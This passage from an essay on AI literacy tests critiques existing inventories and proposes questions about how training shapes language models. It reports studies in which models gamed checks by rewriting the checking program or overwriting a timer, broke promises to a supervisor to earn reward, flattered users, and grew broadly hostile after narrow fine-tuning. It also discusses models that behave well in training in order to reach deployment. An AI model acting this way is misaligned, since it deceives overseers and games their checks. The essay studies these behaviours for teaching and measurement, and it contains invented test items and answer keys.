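Question 17 is typical of those on data and accuracy. Students decide whether it is true that a large language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately in real time, and why. The intended answer is "true", because the model's data may be out of date. That answer is already becoming outdated itself. In another GLAT question, students get credit for knowing that a model can be connected to a source of "real-time and relevant data", so a student who pictures a chatbot with web search could reasonably call the statement in Question 17 false. Product updates will not change the answer to a question about beetles and birds, but Jin and colleagues accept that their test will need revision.

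Question 21 comes closer to asking why a trained model behaves as it does. Students choose what might go wrong with the quality and fairness of hiring when AI screens applications. The correct answer is that the system could reinforce biases in historical hiring data. The other options are that it might overlook unusual achievements, misread small differences in formatting or struggle with several languages. All three could happen, so a student who picks one has chosen a less important problem, and her answer doesn't reveal a specific mistake about training. On the CINS, by contrast, a student who chooses "mutations occur to meet the needs of the population" shows the teacher a specific misconception about mutation.

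In both questions about behaviour, the behaviour also comes from what the data contain. None of the 20 questions asks what happens when developers reward some answers and not others, or train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The question on the "black box" problem describes doctors who can't tell how a model reached its conclusions, but students only have to name the problem.

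A student with a badly mistaken picture of how a language model works could therefore do well on these questions. Suppose she thinks the model keeps a copy of everything it was trained on and looks up the closest passage when someone asks a question. She would expect the model to be out of date, repeat biased records and leak private details, so she would get questions 17, 21 and 25 right. She is like the student who correctly predicts that the beetles will turn brown but thinks they change because they need to.

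She might get question 2 wrong. It asks how a large language model generates text, and the correct option is that it predicts the next word from the words before it. The wrong options include summarising large amounts of web content and filling in templates. Only 27% of the pilot students chose correctly, about the share expected from guessing among four options. Students who did well on the rest of the test were more likely to get this question right, so they were not all guessing. But the published figures don't show which wrong options the other students chose, so we can't tell how many think a model looks things up.

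The low score fits a wider pattern. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults in which 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer understood how they learn to do so. Some evidence suggests that this understanding matters in practice. *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, found that those who knew more about how generative AI works also estimated its abilities more accurately. Either kind of knowledge could have led to the other, or both could come from using chatbots more.

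Technical vocabulary makes low scores on GLAT harder to interpret. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues object that questions on terms such as "tokenization" may show only that a teacher hasn't encountered the words. The same applies to question 4. A person who has watched a chatbot handle an unusual request may understand that it can do tasks nobody trained it for, but not know that this is called zero-shot learning.

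### The question on alignment

One of the five dropped questions was the only one about model alignment, which broadly means making a model behave as people intend. It asked why alignment matters, and only 30% answered correctly. The intended answer was evidently that alignment makes AI systems safer and closer to human values, but another option was that it brings a model's responses closer to what users request. The question may have failed because both answers were good. Many of those who got it wrong may have chosen the option about users' requests, which is easy to defend because many developers count following users' instructions as part of alignment.

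Jin and colleagues dropped the alignment question because its discrimination index was 0.25 and their minimum was 0.30. They describe this index in one place as a point-biserial correlation. For a correlation of that size among 200 students, the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.37, so the true value could have been above the minimum. Question 2 was even harder, but they kept it because its index was 0.38. If the aim was to find out whether students understand alignment, rewording the question would have been better than dropping it. But even a good version would have tested why alignment matters, not how training achieves it.

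Another team made the opposite decision and kept a weak question. *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) reports on an adapted version of GLAT that more than 1.8 million vocational students took. Reliability was only 0.63. The question had a discrimination index of 0.16, and only 8% of students answered it correctly, but the researchers kept it because the sample was so large and they considered its content important. Important content is a sound reason to keep a question, but sample size isn't, because a huge sample only makes it more certain that the question separates students badly. If the question had four options, as in the original, a score of 8% would mean that at least one wrong answer was far more popular than the right one, which would be worth investigating because it may point to a common misconception.

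A high score on GLAT is therefore reasonable evidence that a student knows some consequences of training data, such as bias and outdated answers, but weak evidence that she can explain how training produced a model's behaviour. The wrong answers also provide little information about students' misconceptions. The university test and the AI-CI cover the mechanics of supervised learning more thoroughly, but they focus on how a program learns to classify or predict.

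### A concept inventory for non-experts

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents a test called AICOS, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe as a synthesis of 15 earlier measures, tried on 514 people. Combining older measures is an efficient way to cover AI literacy broadly, but if those measures had no wrong options based on misconceptions about training, combining them won't by itself add any.

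Mannila, Henry and colleagues (2026) come closest to the method behind the CINS in *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)*. They identified key concepts and common misconceptions from published research, experts and data they collected, and used these to write questions whose wrong options have an empirical basis. They then revised the questions with experts and non-experts.

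The developers call the AICI-NE a first draft. It is meant for anyone who uses AI but has not formally studied it, and it covers the core concepts of AI in general, so training can be only one of its subjects. Its method of finding misconceptions could still help someone write a test about training alone.

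## What a test about how training shapes models would need to contain

A test about training needs agreed answers before anyone writes the questions. Biologists had agreed on the core of natural selection for decades when Anderson and colleagues wrote the CINS. Many of the most useful experiments on how training shapes language models date from only 2025 and 2026. Specialists still disagree about what some of them mean, but several ideas are well enough established to test.

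### How training changes a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Training changes only the weights.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it practises on a huge collection of text:

1. The model reads the start of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability.
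2. The computer checks which word actually follows and calculates an error, which is large if the model gave that word a low probability.
3. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little that way.
4. It repeats this with more text.

Suppose the passage is "the beetles hid from the birds", and the model gives "birds" a probability of 0.20 after the first five words. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61. If the change to the weights raises the probability to 0.21, the error falls to 1.56. Developers often follow pretraining with fine-tuning, which can use the same steps on a much smaller set of example answers.

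Reinforcement learning usually comes later, and it needs no text to imitate:

1. The model writes several answers to a request.
2. A grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests.
3. The computer changes the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become slightly more likely, and answers like the low-scoring ones slightly less.
4. It repeats this with other requests.

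OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

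A toy model with a single weight, w, shows how such a preference becomes a habit. Let the chance of mentioning a goblin follow the same curve as the Rasch model:

p = e^w / (1 + e^w)

If an answer with a goblin scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, the average score equals p, and it rises with w at a rate of p(1 − p). If each round of training adds five times this rate to w, the chance of a goblin goes from 10% to 15%, 25%, 45% and then 74%. A real grader's preference would be much weaker, and the computer would have to estimate the rate from a few sampled answers.

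The brown beetles went from 10% to 64% in the same number of rounds. Just as selection can't favour brown beetles if there are none, reinforcement learning can't strengthen a habit that never appears in the model's answers. Its results therefore depend heavily on what the model already does when reinforcement learning begins.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied how models learn to cheat, using an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit two files, one for its solution and one with the program that checked it. It earned the reward by passing the check, which it could do by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the program. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, which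 had cheated in 1.2% of them, or roughly 190. Several of the fine-tuned models then cheated during reinforcement learning, and one did so on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. But an eight-billion-parameter Llama model still hardly cheated, so a few bad examples don't always lead to frequent cheating.

### Where evolution is a poor guide

Training differs from natural selection in two important ways that someone who has just studied the beetles might not expect. The computer usually alters one set of weights, rather than sorting a population as natural selection does. It also calculates the direction of each change from the error or the score, whereas mutations are undirected.

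Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that that direction shifted much more in training runs where the model learned to exploit shortcuts than in clean runs. When they confined the changes to directions typical of clean runs, the model took longer to start exploiting shortcuts. Mutation has no calculated direction that could be confined in this way.

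The four misconceptions about the beetles therefore need marking again:

| Idea | Beetles | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Change happens because the individual needs it | False | False, although each change has a direction |
| Use strengthens a trait and disuse weakens it | False | False in ordinary use, which leaves the weights alone |
| Acquired traits pass to the next generation | False | Partly true, since later training starts from the altered weights |
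| The individual itself changes gradually | False | Largely true, since one set of weights changes in small steps |

The first row needs the most care. The direction comes from the score, which may not reflect what the model or its users need. A medical chatbot needs to be accurate, but if graders prefer confident answers to correct ones, training will make it more confident.

Acquired habits can pass between models. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a different company's model produced the cheating solutions, and other models learned to cheat by training on them. A student who expects a beetle darkened by its food to have dark young would be roughly right if they applied the same reasoning to models.

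The comparison with evolution has some use, since developers try several versions of a model and discard some, and the sampled answers in reinforcement learning compete for reward. But a test about training should not reuse the CINS options with "finch" changed to "model", because a student who had learned biology well might then do worse.

### Ideas with good evidence behind them

Reward can differ from what developers intended. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduce this with King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) gives one reason for the mismatch: people often reward the means to a goal as if it were the goal. The arithmetic puzzle has a mismatch too, because a solution can pass the check without reaching the target.

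The Midas story makes the danger memorable, but it could also teach a misconception. The god who grants Midas's wish understands it and sets out to fulfil it. A student who pictures the model as the god will assume that the model knows what its reward is and aims for it, which is a separate and disputed claim.

A developer's intention, too, can affect a model only through the training data, the scoring and the choice of method. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model to follow a written constitution, whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking these rules, and it learned to break them. The constitution slowed some of the learning, and some of its effects lasted. Training on written intentions therefore does influence a model, but here it did not override the effect of the later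 scores.

Several goals can produce the same behaviour in training. The standard example comes from experiments that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, using the video game CoinRun. An agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. Nobody could have told from its training record whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level, because the two were in the same place.

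The same problem arises with language models. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to predict what motivates AI systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, describes three kinds of motive that could each produce high-scoring behaviour. An AI might value reward or something close to it. It might want power later and behave well to reach deployment. Or it might have a collection of narrower habits, such as flattering users and writing code that passes the visible tests. AIs with any of these motives would behave alike in training but could act very differently afterwards. The argument is about what is possible and does not establish how common each motive is. The follow-up also acknowledges that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

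Behaviour learned in one setting can spread to others. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as in the other answers. OpenAI applied the reward only to that personality, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. Part of the spread may have come from fine-tuning the model on its own answers, some of which mentioned goblins.

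A more worrying case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit starts behaving badly in general. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code may also express hostility towards people. They then added one line to the training examples, telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and tested it without that line. The model still wrote insecure code but was much less likely to misbehave in other ways. They suggest that the line made the bad code less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model's general character to change, but they don't consider this explanation complete.

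Other habits stay in the context where the model learned them. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on habits such as mentioning goblins and agreeing with users' mistakes, each under one of 15 instructions about what character to play. A habit tended to spread if the character was close to the model's default, and not to spread if the character was very different. The correlation between the character's distance from the default and how narrowly the habit spread averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another. An answer key can therefore accept that a habit may spread, but shouldn't require students to say that it will.

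Finally, the weights of most current models stay fixed while people use them. A chatbot can refer to something a user wrote ten minutes earlier because that text is still part of its input. Some products also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A company may later train on these conversations, but that is a new round of training. This answer could go out of date, since researchers are working on models that keep learning while in use.

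### Whether models come to seek reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward changes a model without necessarily becoming what the model pursues. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task over finishing the task without getting reward. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which include the kind of reinforcement learning described above.

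Models have since found many unintended ways to earn high scores. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replied that a model that passes a test by writing the expected outputs into its code has found a bad solution, but need not care about the score itself. He also cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This result is weak evidence about newer and more capable models. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

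Commenters on his post disagree about whether models care about literal reward. One finds it plausible that they do, like people who take drugs. Another doubts that anyone believes this, since evolution didn't make people want to copy their DNA in test tubes. They also disagree about what counts as tampering with the reward. When a model that had to make a program run fast overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero, one commenter thought it had tampered with the reward, while another saw the timer as one of the things the reward depends on.

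Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report the best experiment so far in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task.

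| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in the researchers' sense. But the evidence comes from a single training run, on versions of o3 that had no safety training. Other developers' methods could have different effects.

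This result doesn't settle whether the model was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty usually gave up its task, which looks like preferring reward to finishing the task. But Højmark and colleagues point out that the documents may also have made honesty seem more important in general. A model could also follow a grader's preferences in coding without trying to alter the reward. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between settings, so if a question forced a choice between "models seek reward" and "models do not", neither answer would fit their view well.

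Suppose a test nevertheless asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models seek reward, and counted only "yes" as correct. If 60% of specialists agreed, the other 40% would lose the point, and so would any student they had convinced. The score would measure whether a student agreed with the test's author. Jungwirth's 1977 survey revealed the same problem with teleological wording.

A test could still cover the dispute by asking students to read a short account of the o3 experiment and decide which conclusion it supports, or say what further result would count against reward-seeking. Specialists who disagree about models in general may still agree on what one experiment shows.

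### A proposed answer key

The following key is a proposal that no panel of experts has reviewed. The last column is a guess based on published arguments. The misconceptions are also guesses, because they don't come from students' own explanations.

| Accepted answer | Likely misconception | Evidence | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training adjusts weights in small calculated steps | The model keeps its training texts and looks up answers | The training method itself | Probably high |
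| Ordinary use leaves the weights fixed | A chatbot learns from every conversation | How most current products work | Probably high, but may go out of date |
| What is rewarded can differ from what was intended | Reward tells the model what its developers want | Khalifa and colleagues, OpenAI | Probably high |
| A developer's intention acts only through data, scoring and method | A model understands what its makers meant and aims for it | Khursheed and colleagues, OpenAI | Probably high |
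| Several goals can fit the same behaviour in training | Good behaviour in training proves a good goal | CoinRun, Højmark and colleagues | Probably high |
| Behaviour learned in one setting can spread to others | Training on one task affects only that task | Tan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues | High that it happens, low on why |
| Reward changes behaviour and need not become the model's goal | Any model trained with rewards must want them | CoinRun, Turner's essay | Fairly high, with some dissent |
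| None: whether reinforcement learning usually makes language models seek reward | None | Højmark and colleagues, Turner's posts | **Disputed** |

The words in the key require as much care as "adapt" and "need" do in biology. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, use "reward hacking" to mean passing the check without solving the puzzle, while Turner complains that people also use it to mean tampering with the reward signal. A question that describes what the model did will be clearer than one that uses the term. The first row also needs careful wording, because models can reproduce some training passages word for word, even though they don't look up answers in a stored copy.

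### Two multiple-choice questions

The first proposed question is about the difference between reward and intention:

*A company trains a bank's chatbot by having graders score its answers for accuracy. Nobody notices that the graders also give slightly higher scores to answers that begin with an apology. By the end of training, most answers begin with one. Which statement best explains the change?*

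- A. The company wanted polite answers, and the chatbot picked up on this.
- B. The chatbot stored the best answers and now copies their openings.
- C. The scores favoured apologies, so training made apologies more likely.
- D. Apologies help a chatbot to do its job, so it developed the habit.

Option C is correct. Option A is meant to attract students who think that intentions reach the model directly, and B those who think the model looks up stored answers. Option D parallels the idea that the beetles turned brown because they needed to hide.

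An obvious fifth option would be "The chatbot wanted higher scores and learned that apologies earned them." It would attract many students, but it doesn't belong in this question because some specialists would defend it as a possible result of training, and others would accept it as a loose way of describing C. Without it, specialists on both sides of the dispute can choose C.

Answer C repeats the word "scores" from the description, so a student could choose it just by matching words. Interviews would show how often this happens.

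The second question adapts the problem from CoinRun:

*Developers train a delivery robot in many simulated buildings and reward it for reaching a red door. The door is always at the north end. By the end of training, the robot reaches it every time. The developers then build a new simulation with the red door at the south end. What does the robot's record in training allow them to predict?*

- A. It will go to the red door, because reaching the door earned the reward.
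- B. It will go to the north end, because training creates fixed habits.
- C. It may do either, because both would have earned the reward in training.
- D. It will wander at random, because it has never seen this building.

Option C is correct. A student who thinks a trained system's goal is always whatever earned the reward will choose A. A student who has heard about CoinRun may choose B because they know the experiment's outcome but not the reason for it.

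Option C could also attract students who are just cautious, like those who declined to draw a conclusion about the anteater reserve on the CANS. A companion question could help identify them by putting the door in a different place in every training building. Going north would then have failed most of the time, so the best prediction would be "it will go to the red door." A student who understands the idea should change her answer, while one who always chooses the cautious option will get only the first question right.

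### An open question about "wants"

People who understand how training works still say that a model "wants" things. One commenter on Turner's post admits to saying that reinforcement learning makes an AI want reward, but means only that the AI does things that would score well. A rubric that counted every "wants" as a mistake would therefore fail some specialists, just as a scorer who marked every "in order to" wrong would fail some botanists.

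The proposed question is: *Developers trained a chatbot using scores from graders. It now praises users' poems even when they are bad. Explain how training could have led to this.*

Scorers would first give a point for each of four ideas: the chatbot's answers varied, graders scored the flattering ones higher, training changed the weights in response, and flattering answers became more likely. They would then decide separately what work "wants", or any similar word, is doing in the explanation:

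- **Shorthand:** the explanation still works if "tends to" replaces "wants to". This is not a misconception.
- **Cause of the training change:** the model's own wish reshapes it, with no role for the scores. This is a misconception.
- **Result of training:** the scores came first and produced a model that now tries to please graders. This is a disputed claim, which scorers record without adding or subtracting anything.
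- **Unclear:** the answer doesn't give enough information. Scorers record this too, and ask a follow-up question if they can.

Four invented answers show how the rubric would work:

| Answer | Points | Use of "wants" |
|---|---|---|
| "Flattering answers got better scores, so training made them more common. Basically it wants to be nice." | 2 | Shorthand |
| "It wanted people to like it, so it taught itself to flatter them." | 0 | Cause of the training change: misconception |
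| "Praise scored well, and after a lot of training it wanted good scores and picked whatever it thought the graders would like." | 1 | Result of training: disputed |
| "It wants high scores, so it flatters people." | 0 | Unclear |

The shortest answer could come from a student with any of the other three views. A neutral follow-up would be "How did the chatbot come to want that?" A student who was using shorthand can reply that flattering answers scored well and became more common. One who thinks the wish came first may say that all AI systems want to be liked. Repeating the word "want" could encourage some students to defend that word. A trial should therefore compare this follow-up with "How did that come about?"

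The third answer is the hardest to score. It makes the same kind of claim as Højmark and colleagues, and marking it as a misconception would use the rubric to settle the dispute. But the student has no evidence that this chatbot seeks scores, and the simpler explanation would also account for the flattery. A teacher might reasonably ask what observation would distinguish the two explanations.

### What validation would require

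The first step would be to check whether experts agree with the answer key. They should answer the questions independently, without seeing the intended answers, and explain their choices. The panel would have to include people who disagree about reward-seeking, since like-minded colleagues could agree on almost anything. It should also be larger than the five professors who tried the first version of the CINS. If all five experts on a panel choose the intended answer, the 95% interval for agreement among all such experts runs from 48% to 100%. If 18 out of 20 do, it runs from about 68% to 99%. A question that divides the panel should be reworded or dropped.

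Next, the test's developers would collect explanations from students and use them to rewrite the wrong options. They would then interview students to learn why they choose each option, since "the chatbot picked up on this" could mean several things.

The examples need to vary as well, because the organism and the trait affect how students explain evolution. Students may talk about wishes more when explaining a chatbot that flatters people than a program that sorts photographs, and more when a habit is harmful than when it is harmless. Researchers could use one frame for many questions, as ACORNS does, and change one feature at a time: the kind of system, whether training added or removed the habit, or whether the developers wanted it. One question could draw on experiments by Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an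 added instruction to speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the model replied in English but still often used capitals. Few students will know this example, so they would have to reason about it.

Researchers would also have to compare scores before and after teaching. A class that learns how training works should improve more than a similar class that spends the same time learning to write prompts. Without the second class, researchers couldn't rule out that scores rose because students had taken the test before or followed the news. The questions after the course should use new examples, or students may just remember the answers to earlier ones. It would also help to show that people who train models for a living score higher than people who only use them.

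Supervision matters even more for this test than for tests of natural selection, because a student working at home could ask one of the systems the test is about. The expert panel would also have to repeat its review, perhaps every year, because correct answers may change. For example, if chatbots begin to update their weights during conversations, the answer key would be wrong to reject the claim that they learn from every conversation.
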